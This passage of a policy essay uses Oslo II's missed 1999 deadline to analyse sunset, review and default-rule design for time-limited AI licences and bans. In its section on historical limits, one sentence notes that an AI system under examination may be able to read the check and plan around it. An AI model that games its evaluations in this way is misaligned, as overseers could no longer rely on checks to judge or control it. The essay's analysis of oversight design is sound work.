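# Sunset clauses and interim arrangements: what Oslo II's missed five-year deadline suggests for time-limited AI rules

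## What a time limit does and how it can fail

On 28 September 1995 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed the *Israeli-Palestinian Interim Agreement on the West Bank and the Gaza Strip*, or Oslo II. The agreement divided the West Bank into three kinds of area, with different shares of Palestinian and Israeli control, and provided for an elected Palestinian Council to govern during a transitional period "not exceeding five years". That period ran from 4 May 1994, when the two sides signed an earlier agreement on Gaza and Jericho, to 4 May 1999. The parties were to negotiate a permanent settlement during that time, but they never reached one.

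The interim arrangement continued after the deadline passed. In November 2026 Limor Son Har-Melech, a member of the Israeli parliament, submitted a bill to repeal the Oslo accords, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Otzma Yehudit MK submits bill to repeal Oslo Accords*. Such a bill would have little point if the accords had ended on their own 27 years earlier. Some parts of the arrangement have ended, but by government decision rather than because the deadline passed. Eichner (2026), in *Israel cancels Hebron Accords, takes powers from Palestinian municipality*, reports that Israel shifted planning authority over Jewish Hebron and key holy sites to its own bodies, although The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign Ministry denies claim of Hebron Agreement's cancellation* records an official denial that Israel had annulled the agreement behind those arrangements.

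So a deadline can pass while the arrangement it was meant to end stays in place. This matters for artificial intelligence because time limits are a popular way to regulate a technology that changes faster than legislation does. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) would prefer that legislators pass few AI statutes, but recommend expiry dates for those they do pass. A regulator might also license a product for two years while evidence comes in, or ban one for eighteen months while it develops permanent rules. All of these measures are temporary, but differences in how they are drafted may determine how they end.

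### The day after the date

A *sunset clause* ends a law, licence or agreement on a stated date unless someone acts to renew it. A *review clause* requires someone to evaluate a rule by a stated date but does not by itself end the rule. The British *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) draw much the same distinction. A *target date* is weaker than either because the parties only aim to do something by then, and the text sets no consequence for missing it.

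Suppose a regulator lets a company deploy an AI system that reads chest X-rays in hospitals. The company has not yet shown how often the system misses tumours in different groups of patients, so the licence requires it to collect that evidence and sets a date of 1 March 2029. When that date arrives, the company has sent in half its data, the regulator is short of staff, and nobody does anything.

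If the licence has a sunset clause, it is void on 2 March, and hospitals must switch the system off however well it works. If it has a review clause, the regulator has breached a duty and might have to answer for that in court, but hospitals can keep using the system. If the licence contains only an aim to issue permanent rules by 1 March, nobody has breached an obligation and nothing changes on 2 March.

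Drafters can combine a review clause with a sunset clause. A British government statement on Parallel Parliament (2011), a website that republishes parliamentary records, describes a policy that requires ministers to publish a review of certain regulations within five years. If a regulation also has a sunset clause, ministers may also have to renew it to stop it from lapsing.

The *default rule* is what applies after a time limit passes if nobody has acted. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) treats this as the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one, since a legislature can always extend the one or repeal the other. The difference matters because a new statute must clear every committee and vote in its path, and an opponent needs to stop it only once. The first United States Congress put an end date on import duties after Elbridge Gerry argued that, without one,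 the president or a single house could block a repeal.

A default can also depend on evidence. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) describe a conditional sunset, under which a law expires unless it meets a condition fixed in advance, such as a favourable evaluation. In one version, a good evaluation only allows the legislature to renew the law, which still expires if the legislature does nothing. In the other, a good evaluation keeps the law in force automatically. The X-ray company's licence could have the same date and test under either version, but only the second would keep it in force after a good evaluation if nobody acted.

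The trigger can also be an event rather than a date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, proposes that each governance document list the events that end its validity (such as a large change to the data a system retrieves from), set a maximum interval before revalidation even if none of those events occurs, and name who must start the revalidation. It finds no current AI governance instrument that does this, and calls the default "implicit permanent validity".

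In a negotiated arrangement, the *final settlement* is the set of permanent rules that the interim arrangement postpones. A *standstill clause* is a promise not to change the situation while the parties negotiate that settlement. If the clause binds until the final settlement and has no end date of its own, it can prolong the interim regime for as long as the talks fail. *Legal Aspects of the 'May 4 Issue'* (Rostow, 1999) includes such a reading of Oslo from Joel Singer, who helped Israel negotiate the accords.

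### Four outcomes, two of them failures

Before a time-limited arrangement such as the X-ray licence expires, the regulator may review whether it is still needed, then renew it or end it. The arrangement may also continue past its intended end without a decision that it should, which is called *hardening*, or end without anyone having judged whether it was still needed, which is called an *unreviewed lapse*.

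Only hardening and unreviewed lapse are failures of design. A time limit is meant to bring about a decision when people know more than they did at the start. A regulator that studies the tumour data and then renews or withdraws the licence has made that decision. If it decides wrongly, the fault lies in the evidence or the judgement, and a better-drafted date would not have helped. Renewal and expiry rates therefore don't show whether sunset clauses work unless we also know whether anyone reviewed the evidence.

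When a time-limited law lapses, it is sometimes hard to tell whether the legislature judged it unnecessary or could not agree on what to do. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years and, as Underhill and Ayres note, directed the Attorney General to study the ban's effect on violent and drug-trafficking crime. When the ten years were up, members proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress did not do so, and the ban lapsed.

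Officials may also carry out a formal review without seriously examining the rules. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recounts that nine US federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little, whereas a study of hundreds of later reviews by 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or eliminated text 90 percent of the time. A gap that wide suggests that a duty to review does little to determine how seriously officials will take it, although a low rate of change might just mean that the rules were sound. A renewal that nobody examined counts as hardening, even if there was a vote.

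Interim arrangements usually harden through *reliance*, meaning the investment, habits and institutions that people build on them, which make them hard to end. By 2029 the hospitals may have reorganised their radiology departments around the X-ray system. Supporters of sunset clauses reply that an expiry date puts the burden of proof on those who want a rule to continue. In its paper on sunset legislation and review clauses, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, doubts that this formal shift makes much difference, because the ministries, specialist agencies and interest groups that secured a regulation still have the expertise and the shared interest to defend it.

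Rules also lapse without review for more ordinary reasons, mostly workload. From 1 April 2015, thousands of Australian legislative instruments began to expire unless someone intervened. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Sunsetting legislative instruments* explains that a decision to continue one with significant effects would normally require an impact analysis. Letting one expire requires no impact statement, according to guidance from OBPR (2021), the Australian government's regulatory review office. An overworked department can therefore avoid an analysis by letting a useful rule expire. The British government faced the same danger on a larger scale with the EU law it had kept after leaving the union, most of which was due to expire at the end of 2023. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Controversial sunset date scrapped from Retained EU Law Bill* (2023) describes heavy pressure on ministers over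 the volume of law and the time available to review it. Ministers dropped the sunset clause that May.

### Permissions and restrictions

A *conditional licence* lets a developer deploy a product for a limited time while it is still gathering required evidence. A *temporary deployment restriction* bans or limits the release or use of an AI system for a limited time. The same default rule helps opposite parties in the two cases, because automatic expiry ends a developer's permission under a licence but frees a developer from a restriction.

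| If nobody acts by the date | The arrangement ends | The arrangement continues |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional licence | The system comes off the market, which suits opponents of deployment | The system stays in use without the promised evidence, which suits the developer |
| Temporary deployment restriction | The developer may release the system, whether or not anyone has assessed it | The ban stays, which suits those who wanted the restriction |

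Whoever benefits from the default has a reason to delay a decision. A company whose licence is about to expire has good reason to finish its studies and press for a decision, while a company waiting for a ban to expire would prefer that no decision came. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) sees a version of this problem in a fixed-term treaty limiting the computing power that developers may use to train AI. Developers who felt sure that the treaty would lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and everyone with a stake in the renewal vote could time their lobbying to the end date.

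Accidental lapses also differ in whether they can be reversed. If a licence lapses by oversight, the regulator can issue a new one, though patients lose a useful tool in the meantime. But no regulator can recall the copies if a ban lapses and a developer publishes a system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A drafter who wants the more cautious outcome whenever no one acts would put a sunset clause in the licence but not in the ban, although a ban with no end can withhold a beneficial system for years. An argument for sunset clauses in one setting therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

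### The case for time limits, and the case against

The main argument for time limits is that people learn over time. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany writes that legislating too early may discourage discovery, while legislating too late may mean the harm is already well under way. A temporary rule lets lawmakers act early without a lasting commitment. Gersen calls this staged decision-making and argues that it is most useful where first judgements are likely to be wrong. His leading example is newly recognised risks, which the public often overestimates at first. States seem to reason similarly when they make treaties. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) built a formal model in which states that are less sure how an agreement will divide the gains are more likely to limit its duration and plan to renegotiate. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested related predictions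 on a random sample of international agreements and found strong support for them. Supporters of time limits tend to omit Gersen's caveat that the better information may go to waste if legislators examine measures less carefully because they are temporary.

Time limits may also make the first agreement easier to reach, because opponents have less to lose if they believe the rule will expire. Suppose a rule imposes a loss of $v$ on its opponents every year, and they value each year at a fraction $\delta$ of the year before. In Gersen's simplest case, where nobody repeals or extends anything, their total loss is $v/(1-\delta)$ under a permanent rule and $v(1-\delta^n)/(1-\delta)$ under a rule lasting $n$ years. With $\delta = 0.9$, the loss from a five-year rule is about 41 percent of the loss from a permanent one, which is a real concession. But if opponents see an 80 percent chance that the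 rule will become permanent after five years, their expected loss rises to 88 percent, and little of the concession remains.

The evidence on whether a time limit makes agreement easier is mixed. Underhill and Ayres report a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 randomly selected bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009, in which 13 percent of bills with sunset provisions passed, against 5 percent of permanent ones. In Underhill and Ayres's own experiment, 1,639 American adults read a proposed law with no sunset, an ordinary sunset or a conditional one. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more supportive of conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more supportive of liberal ones. The experiment isolates the effect of the clause, which a comparison of real bills cannot fully do, but survey respondents are not legislators trading votes.

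One argument against time limits is that they create instability. Firms and households hesitate to invest on the strength of a rule that may expire. Underhill and Ayres cite tax credits for renewable energy, whose end date may have deterred the long-term investment that the credits needed to work. Frazier worries in particular about vague sunset clauses, which leave companies guessing how far to adjust their operations. Each time a rule nears expiry, interest groups must also lobby again for what they had already won, and legislators can extract concessions from those who fear losing a favoured policy. One survey that Underhill and Ayres cite found that twelve US states had given up regular sunset reviews of their agencies, for reasons that included the money and time the reviews took and intensive lobbying by vested interests. Kysar (2011) denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers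 better information or more flexibility at all. If that is right, the argument that time limits help lawmakers learn loses most of its force, and sunset clauses are left as a bargaining device that is expensive to run.

### What one historical case can contribute

Oslo II shows that hardening can happen, even on a matter that both parties cared about intensely. Its long public record also lets us examine what the text required, who gained from waiting, and what people had built on the interim rules by the time the deadline passed. But one case cannot show how often this happens, and it is hard to separate the effect of the drafting from other factors, including violence, changes of government and a large imbalance of power between the parties. The legal setting was also unusual. A company with an expiring licence can usually turn to a court for a definitive reading of its terms, but the parties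 to Oslo II had no such court for the May 1999 provisions, as Herbert Hansell, a former State Department legal adviser, observed in an opinion that Rostow summarises.

AI also differs from earlier cases. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for controls on frontier AI, says the older oversight mechanisms it borrows were built for slower developments within one country, and for risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. It adds that an AI system under examination may be able to read the check and plan around it, a problem that parties to a border dispute have not faced. Other interim settlements can show whether Oslo II was unusual, and bargaining experiments can vary the deadline while keeping other conditions the same. Estimating how often time limits lead to a given outcome requires counting what happened to large numbers of temporary laws and conditional approvals. Only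 the AI rules already in force can show whether any of those rates apply to AI.

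## The dates in the Oslo II text and the dispute over their meaning

By early 1999 many people expected the Oslo accords to terminate on 4 May. Hansell and Rostow (1999) examined that expectation in *Legal Implications of May 4, 1999*, written for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, an American think tank, and neither accepted it. Oslo II contains several dates, but none on which the agreement itself ends. However, the text also gave some support to the view that the accords would terminate, and the dispute was over what the five-year limit applied to.

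### Three agreements and a five-year period

Israel had controlled the West Bank and the Gaza Strip since the June 1967 war. In September 1993, its government and the PLO exchanged letters of mutual recognition and then signed the *Declaration of Principles on Interim Self-Government Arrangements* (1993), often called Oslo I. It set out a plan for an elected Council and a five-year transition, during which the parties would negotiate the issues they had put off, including Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements, security arrangements and borders.

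Under the Declaration, the five years would begin when Israel withdrew from Gaza and Jericho. The *Agreement on the Gaza Strip and the Jericho Area*, which the parties signed in Cairo on 4 May 1994, started the period on the day of signing instead. Oslo II replaced that agreement in September 1995 and extended Palestinian self-government to populated parts of the West Bank.

In Area A the Council took charge of civil affairs, internal security and public order. In Area B it took charge of civil affairs and of public order among Palestinians, while Israel kept overriding responsibility for security. Israel kept control of land and security in Area C, the rest of the West Bank. The parties agreed to transfer Area C gradually to Palestinian jurisdiction, except for matters they had reserved for the final talks. The *Israeli-Palestinian Interim Agreement on the West Bank and the Gaza Strip* defines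 the three areas only "until the completion of the first phase of the further redeployments". These redeployments were to be later withdrawals of Israeli troops to specified military locations.

### What was to follow a missed date

The five-year limit appears in two places in Oslo II. The preamble describes the aim of the negotiations as establishing a Council and its elected head (the *ra'ees*, Arabic for chief or president) for no more than five years from 4 May 1994. Article III(4) turns this into a rule, under which both "shall be elected for a transitional period not exceeding five years" from that date. The article does not cover what happens if the term runs out before the parties reach a settlement. It does not provide for a second election, let members stay on until successors replace them, or return their powers to Israel.

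Unlike an ordinary term of office, the limit also ended on a fixed date, no matter when the Council was elected. The first Council, elected in January 1996, could serve for a little over three years, while a Council elected in May 1998 could have served for only one year.

Israel's further redeployments had a firmer timetable. Article XI(2) required three phases at six-month intervals, all complete within 18 months of the Council's inauguration, and three other articles repeat the 18-month limit. The parties made the redeployments an obligation by writing that they "will be" carried out, but did not specify how much land each phase would cover or set a penalty for delay.

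Here the agreement does contain a default rule. Under Article I(1), Israel "shall continue to exercise powers and responsibilities not so transferred", so any land it had not handed over when the 18 months ended would stay under Israeli control until it did so. The original period ran out in September 1997. More than a year later, in *The Wye River Memorandum* of October 1998, the parties were still arranging the first two phases, which together would move 13 percent of the West Bank out of Area C. They referred the third phase to a committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process* notes that Israel, for its part, found Palestinian cooperation against terrorism deficient. Under the default rule, however, the delay kept land from the Palestinians regardless of who was to blame for it.

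The parties opened permanent status talks at Taba in Egypt on 5 May 1996, one day after the deadline Article XXXI(5) set for starting them and in the final phase of an Israeli election campaign. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel-Palestinian Joint Communique, Taba* (1996) describes a largely symbolic start. The parties created a steering group, left its meeting times to be agreed later, and set no date for finishing the talks. They had held only that one meeting when they signed the Wye memorandum. A ceremony can easily satisfy a duty to begin negotiating, and Oslo II attached no consequence to missing the start date.

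Neither the Declaration nor the main text of Oslo II sets a deadline for agreeing on a permanent settlement. Readers inferred one from the length of the transitional period. The Wye memorandum named 4 May 1999, but as a "mutual goal" that both sides would make a determined effort to reach.

Oslo II required no review of the interim regime as a whole, but it did provide for review of some smaller matters. Article XIII required the parties to review the procedures for moving Palestinian police around Area B within six months of the first redeployment, and Article XII let either side request a review of the security arrangements.

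### Provisions with no end date

Article XXXI(1) brought the agreement into force on the day of signing, but no matching provision sets when it ends. A later paragraph of the same article keeps certain maps in effect "for the duration of this Agreement", but the main text never gives that duration.

The standstill clause, Article XXXI(7), forbids either side to take any step that would change the status of the West Bank or Gaza "pending the outcome of the permanent status negotiations". In the next paragraph, the parties promise to preserve the two territories as a single unit, but only "during the interim period". Since the drafters used two different measures of time, it is hard to argue that they meant the standstill to end with the five-year interim period.

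It is less clear when the standstill would end. The parties did not define "outcome", which could mean a signed agreement or the final collapse of the talks. They also did not define a change of status. The PLO Negotiations Affairs Department counts settlement building as a breach and puts the number of settlers at 257,700 in 1993 and 365,000 by the beginning of 2000. Singer, the former Israeli negotiator, gave a unilateral declaration of Palestinian statehood and an Israeli annexation as examples of forbidden steps. If the clause covered only formal acts of that kind, it froze the territory's legal position but let conditions on the ground keep changing.

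Under Article XXXI(6), the no-prejudice clause, nothing in Oslo II was to prejudge the final talks, and neither party gave up any existing right, claim or position by signing. Without such a clause, a concession that a party meant to last five years might count against it permanently. But the clause also made the end of the period harder to deal with, because it let each side argue, as both did in 1998, that its older rights would apply if the interim rules ended.

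Article XXI set out how to settle disagreements. The parties would go first to the relevant joint committee, then to a Liaison Committee, which had equal numbers from each side and decided only by agreement. If that failed, they could agree on a method of conciliation, and if conciliation failed, they could agree to arbitration. A party that benefited from leaving a question open could therefore keep it open by withholding consent.

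### The argument over 4 May

Nasser al-Kidwa, who represented the PLO at the United Nations, told a Washington Institute conference in October 1998 that the Declaration and Oslo II would both expire on 4 May 1999. He hoped for a settlement by then, or at least an agreed extension of perhaps six months. If neither happened, he said, Palestinian leaders would reaffirm the independence they had declared in 1988 and turn the interim institutions into those of a state. He argued that the basis for this was the Palestinian people's right to self-determination under international law, not Oslo, and that no interim agreement could displace that right.

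By April 1999 he was making a narrower argument. According to *CEIRPP meeting* (1999), a press release from a UN committee on Palestinian rights, he said that the transitional period would end and the mandates of the Council and the presidency would expire with it, leaving "a dangerous legal and political vacuum". He said that doing nothing would lead at best to an unlimited transitional period. He also argued that Palestinian actions after the period ended could not be inconsistent with the agreements.

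The text supports al-Kidwa on the mandates, because Article III(4) limits the Council's term. It doesn't support his further conclusion that everything else expired, and the standstill clause counts against his claim that the Palestinians could act freely once the period was over. The PLO's own requests also fit poorly with full expiry. Al-Kidwa (1999), *Letter dated 3 May 1999 from the Permanent Observer of Palestine*, forwarded an appeal from Yasser Arafat, the PLO chairman, asking other states to compel Israel to carry out its outstanding obligations under the Interim Agreement. One possible reply is that obligations already due survive the end of an agreement, and the redeployments were long overdue.

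The Palestinian claim to statehood is a separate matter, and nothing in Oslo II defeats it. Article XXXI(6) preserved whatever right the Palestinians already had, though Article XXXI(7) may have barred them from acting on it unilaterally while the talks were pending.

Singer replied at the same conference that the accords "contain no expiration clause". He described them as a pyramid, with the letters of recognition at the top, the Declaration below them, and then the agreements that implemented the Declaration, including Oslo II. He conceded that the implementing agreements were time-limited. But the letters have no end date, and he argued that they committed both sides to resolve their dispute only by negotiation, so parties who ran out of time had to extend the talks rather than act alone.

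The Israeli government conceded less. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 19 April 1999 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1999), Ambassador Dore Gold called 4 May "a suggested target date alone" and wrote that the interim arrangements would continue until the talks concluded. He pointed to the lack of an end date and to the standstill clause, which also mentions no date. He also noted that when the parties missed target dates for the Gaza-Jericho Agreement in 1994 and for a protocol on Hebron in 1997, the existing arrangements stayed in force until they agreed on new ones.

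Gold was right about the missing end date, but his description of 4 May as a mere target is only partly accurate. He wrote that the agreements call the date an "aim" or "mutual goal". "Mutual goal" comes from the Wye memorandum, three years after Oslo II, and refers to reaching a settlement. In the Declaration and the preamble to Oslo II, the "aim" is to establish the Council for a limited period. Article III(4) uses "shall" and "not exceeding", which set a maximum rather than an aim, and Gold's reading gives those words almost no effect.

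As a fallback, Singer argued that if the accords did expire, all the powers Israel had transferred should revert to it, because it remained the source of authority throughout the territory. Oslo II leaves untransferred powers with Israel, but no article provides for returning the transferred ones, and in the preamble the parties recognise the peace process as "irreversible". Still, Singer's argument suggests why a plain expiry clause might have been dangerous for the Palestinians, who could have lost the self-government they had without gaining a state.

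Hansell thought that the terms of the Council and its head did end on 4 May. But he found it hard to believe that the parties meant self-government to continue with nobody governing, or the whole legal structure to end that day. He concluded that the agreements survived, and that the institutions could continue if both sides wanted this or merely acquiesced. In his view, either party could repudiate the accords only if the other definitively failed in its essential obligations, above all the duty to negotiate a final settlement.

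Hansell's reading fits the text best of the four because it gives effect to both the Council's term and the standstill. It is less helpful on who could lawfully fill the gap when the term ended. The Washington Institute reports that in February 1999 a Palestinian official announced a court ruling that Arafat alone would determine the Council's term. Oslo II gave him no such power. Hansell's test for repudiation has a similar difficulty. He insisted that perfunctory talks would not satisfy the duty to negotiate, but under Article XXI neither party could force the other to arbitrate that question.

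Rostow also suggested that Article III(4) might apply only to the first Council, so that new elections could keep the process going beyond the deadline. He observed that a government schedules road repairs and decides property rights without regard to an end date, and that Oslo II seemed in most respects to create such a government. The parties had also missed deadlines before. They signed the Gaza-Jericho Agreement almost five months after the due date of 13 December 1993, yet the Declaration remained in force. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's prime minister, had remarked that "no dates are sacred". At a forum in April 1999, recorded in *The Legal Implications of May 4, 1999* (Rostow, 1999), Rostow added that the parties could hardly have meant schools and routine policing to stop after five years.

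This is persuasive about the parties' intent but less so about the text, in which the five years run from 4 May 1994, not from each election. A second Council elected in June 1999 would have had none of that period left to serve.

The two sides' legal positions prevented an agreed extension, which would have avoided the problem. Singer explained at the April forum that Prime Minister Binyamin Netanyahu could not accept a short extension without undermining his claim that the agreements continued anyway. Arafat could not let them continue indefinitely, because that would give Israel too much leverage. 4 May passed with only scattered protests, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Tuesday, May 4, 1999* (1999).

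Later legal writing mostly favoured the view that the accords survived the deadline. Watson's book *The Oslo Accords* concludes that they were binding and that neither side had committed a breach serious enough to justify ending them. Singer's review, also titled *The Oslo Accords* (2002), explains that their binding force was in question because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the usual rules for interpreting treaties, applies only to agreements between states. In *Watson* (2002), a far more critical review, the lawyer Ardi Imseis agrees that the accords were binding in principle. But he objects that Watson barely discusses the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians under occupation and may make many of Oslo's most important provisions void from the start. If so, the validity of those provisions never depended on the five-year limit.

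### An expiry clause the same parties did write

Eighteen months before Oslo II, Israel and the PLO had set a time limit that worked. After the killing of 29 Palestinians at a Hebron mosque in February 1994, they agreed to bring unarmed foreign observers into the city. The *Text of Israeli-PLO agreement on security arrangements in Hebron* gave the observers three months and allowed an extension only if both sides consented. According to JTA's *Six Months After the Hebron Massacre Observer Team Packs Up*, a spokesman for the observers said that Arafat had asked for an extension and that Israel had rejected it. Yaacobi (1994), in *Letter dated 16 August 1994 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, maintained that Israel had received no formal request and that the mission was complete. In both accounts, Israel had not consented to an extension, so the observers had to leave.

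The Gaza-Jericho Agreement of May 1994 had the opposite default. Under its Article XXIII, the arrangements would "remain in force until and to the extent superseded" by the Interim Agreement or another agreement between the parties. The negotiators of Oslo II therefore had recent models for both an expiry rule and a continuation rule, but adopted neither for the agreement as a whole. Israel could argue that parties who wanted the agreement to expire would have said so, as they did in Hebron, while the PLO could argue that parties who wanted it to continue indefinitely would have repeated the 1994 wording. The wording alone doesn't show why the negotiators chose neither rule. Perhaps they expected a settlement in time, or perhaps neither side would have signed the other's preferred default.

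### What kind of clause it was

The five-year limit was a fixed term for the Council and its head, with no default rule for the day after it ended. For the permanent settlement, it was only a target date. Nothing in the main text ended Oslo II on 4 May 1999, so the limit was not a sunset clause for the agreement. Nobody had a duty to assess the interim regime before that day, so it was not a review clause either. The provisions that determined what would happen next had no end date. Under them, untransferred land stayed with Israel, and neither side could change the territory's status while the talks were pending.

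A regulator could make the same mistake with the X-ray licence. Suppose it appointed a supervisory board until 1 March 2029, announced that it hoped to have permanent rules by then, and barred any change to the licence until those rules were ready. On 2 March the board would have no mandate, but the hospitals could go on using the system.

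## What happened after 4 May 1999 and how far the text explains it

Yasser Arafat had threatened to declare a Palestinian state on 4 May 1999. Netanyahu had made clear that Israel would respond by annexing the West Bank land still under its control, according to CBS News' *Oslo Plus Five* (1999). The PLO's Central Council met in Gaza from 27 to 29 April and voted overwhelmingly to delay a declaration until after the Israeli election on 17 May. CBS News' *PLO Puts Off Statehood* reports that the United States and the European Union had urged Arafat to wait because they feared Israeli countermeasures would end the peace process. The Palestinian leadership apparently also wanted to avoid giving Netanyahu an issue to campaign on.

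The Nation's *Palestinians on Hold* describes a minority at the council meeting, including four observers from the Islamist movement Hamas, who argued that 4 May should free the Palestinians from the political, security and territorial limits in the interim agreements. Most of the hundred or so delegates preferred not to defy world opinion. The council did authorise some preparations for statehood, including work towards elections, CBS News reported.

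Arafat was in Ireland on 4 May. The Palestinian Authority (PA), the government that grew out of the agreements, held no ceremonies, and a clash with Israeli soldiers in Hebron injured 17 Palestinians, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies. The Clinton administration wanted to extend the transition by about a year. Its envoy, Dennis Ross, told CBS News that a year would be enough if the parties were seriously committed to working together, but that otherwise even twenty years would not be. A UN committee on Palestinian rights also hoped for a settlement within about a year, as its chairman wrote in the United Nations' *Letter dated 4 May 1999 from the Chairman of the Committee* (1999).

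Ehud Barak defeated Netanyahu in the May election, and on 4 September he and Arafat signed the Sharm el-Sheikh Memorandum. In the text that the United Nations published, the parties agreed to resume permanent status talks by 13 September 1999. They promised "a determined effort" to reach a framework agreement within five months of resuming talks, and said they "will conclude" a full agreement within a year. The promise of a full agreement was firmer than the "mutual goal" of the Wye memorandum, but the parties again set no consequence for breaking it.

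The two sides missed the first date in February 2000. That July, President Clinton tried to shorten the process by bringing both leaders to Camp David, where they could not agree on the permanent status issues. Jerusalem Story's *Sharm El Sheikh Memorandum* notes that Israeli and American officials blamed the Palestinians. The second intifada, a Palestinian uprising far deadlier than the first, began in late September, two weeks after the second date passed. Later rounds of talks, including one in 2013 and 2014, also failed.

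### How much of the interim regime hardened

| | At the start | Around 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli settlers, including East Jerusalem | 257,700 (1993) | 365,000 (start of 2000) | about 695,000 (2023) |
| Area C as a share of the West Bank | 72–74% (1995) | about 60% | about 60% |
| Election of the Palestinian legislature | January 1996 | none | last held in 2006, next due in September 2027 |

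The first two settler figures come from the PLO. The third is the sum of 465,000 settlers in the West Bank and 230,000 in East Jerusalem, from UN reports cited in the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*. The PLO's totals are so high that they almost certainly include East Jerusalem too. Shlomo Ben-Ami, Barak's foreign minister, gives a much steeper rise in Project Syndicate's *The Slow, Tragic Death of the Oslo Accords*, from 115,000 in 1993 to roughly 700,000 thirty years later. But his first figure seems to exclude East Jerusalem and his second to include it, which makes growth of about 2.7 times look sixfold.

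On the more consistent figures, the settler population grew by 15,000 to 18,000 a year before 2000 and by about 14,000 a year afterwards, so the missed deadline did not set off the growth. The growth was already making the interim rules harder to replace during the years meant for replacing them.

At Wye, Israel promised to move 13 percent of the West Bank out of Area C, which roughly matches the fall in Area C's share. Israel transferred 2 percent under Netanyahu, and Barak agreed at Sharm el-Sheikh to transfer the remaining 11 percent in three steps. Jerusalem Story describes the Sharm memorandum as never implemented. That is true of its timetable for a settlement, but the change in area shares suggests that Israel made most or all of the transfers. But Israel never carried out the third redeployment, and the default rule has kept the rest of Area C under Israeli control since.

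The Palestinian Council was the part of the regime with a firm end date, and it too outlasted its term. Members elected in 1996 kept their seats until 2006, almost seven years after their mandate ran out. Palestinians have not elected a legislature since. In July 2026 President Mahmoud Abbas called an election for 28 November. Xinhua's *Abbas sets Nov. 28 for Palestinian legislative elections* (2026) links the earlier postponements to the split between Hamas and his party, Fatah. By October he had postponed this election too, to 11 September 2027, according to *President Abbas sets September 11, 2027* from WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency. The Jerusalem Post's *Palestinian President Abbas postpones legislative elections until late 2027* lists Israeli military attacks, settler violence, restrictions on movement and the withholding of Palestinian revenue among the reasons given.

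That revenue comes from a customs arrangement that the parties agreed in 1994 and carried into Oslo II. Israel collects import taxes on goods bound for the Palestinian territories and owes the proceeds to the PA. It still collects the taxes but has refused to hand them over since June 2025, according to *The Quiet Annexation of Areas A and B*, a report by Peace Now, an Israeli group that campaigns against settlements.

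Water is also still largely under Israeli control. An annex to Oslo II regulates its use. The International Court of Justice cites UN reports that Palestinians need military permits to build or maintain water installations and must buy large amounts of water from Israel at a high price. But Israel had placed the territory's water under military control in 1967, so Oslo II prolonged an existing dependence.

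Other parts of the regime have weakened. The Israeli army has carried out raids in Area A since about 2001, although the Palestinians are responsible for security there. Peace Now counts 26 outposts (settlements built without formal Israeli approval) in Area B, where the PA is supposed to control planning, and reports that the army has issued orders seizing land in Areas A and B for settlement purposes. This evidence comes from a campaign group, but the Israeli government has also openly taken back some powers.

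In December 2025 an Israeli planning council took planning authority over Hebron's Cave of the Patriarchs from the city's Palestinian municipality. The municipality and the Islamic trust for the site, which is holy to Jews and Muslims, had rejected a plan to roof part of it. When Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich claimed in June 2026 to have ended the wider Hebron arrangement, the Foreign Ministry replied that the only change concerned Jewish heritage sites and the Jewish community. According to The Jerusalem Post, the ministry blamed years of non-cooperation by the municipality. Abbas's office said the move violated international law.

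Neither side has formally ended the accords. In May 2026 Netanyahu, who was prime minister again, asked a ministerial committee to postpone its discussion of an earlier repeal bill from Son Har-Melech, and it did. Her November bill would also cancel the Hebron and Wye agreements and require Israel to take back the territory it handed over, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some Israeli politicians now defend Palestinian autonomy as a policy in its own right. Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister, supported it for Areas A and B in June. *Response to Bennett* (Baruch, 2026) collected counterproposals from members of Netanyahu's Likud party, including repeal. Abbas objects to Israel's changes but still governs through the institutions the accords created.

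Israel has therefore kept the provisions that leave it in control of land and taxes, and set aside some of those that limited it, without ending the agreement. The same could happen to a conditional licence. A developer might keep its permission to deploy after the deadline while its duties, such as submitting safety data, fall out of use.

### What the International Court of Justice made of the accords

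In December 2022 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of Israel's policies in the territories it had occupied since 1967. In July 2024 the judges advised, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence there was unlawful. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment does, but this one is the closest any international court has come to ruling on the effect of the interim agreements.

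Three participants had argued that the accords recognised Israel's right to stay to meet its security needs. The International Court of Justice answered that the accords permit neither annexation nor a permanent presence for that purpose. Oslo II provides that Israel "shall continue" to carry certain responsibilities and "shall retain" certain powers, which the judges read as preserving some of an occupier's existing powers without adding any. They also relied on Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which no agreement between an occupier and the local authorities can deprive people of the convention's protection. Imseis had made a similar argument against Watson's book in 2002.

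The court did not decide whether the accords expired in 1999. It quoted the standstill clause and said it would take the accords into account "as appropriate". But it held that an occupier cannot leave a population indefinitely "in a state of suspension and uncertainty" while absorbing parts of its territory. On that reasoning, a default rule can keep an interim arrangement running for decades without making it a permanent right.

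Vice-President Julia Sebutinde dissented, arguing that the parties should settle the conflict through negotiations within the existing framework, including the accords. Some states had warned that an opinion might damage those negotiations, while others replied that the talks had been stalled for years. The court declined to speculate about the effect. It gave its opinion 25 years after the disputed date, and only because the General Assembly had requested one.

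### Why the talks failed

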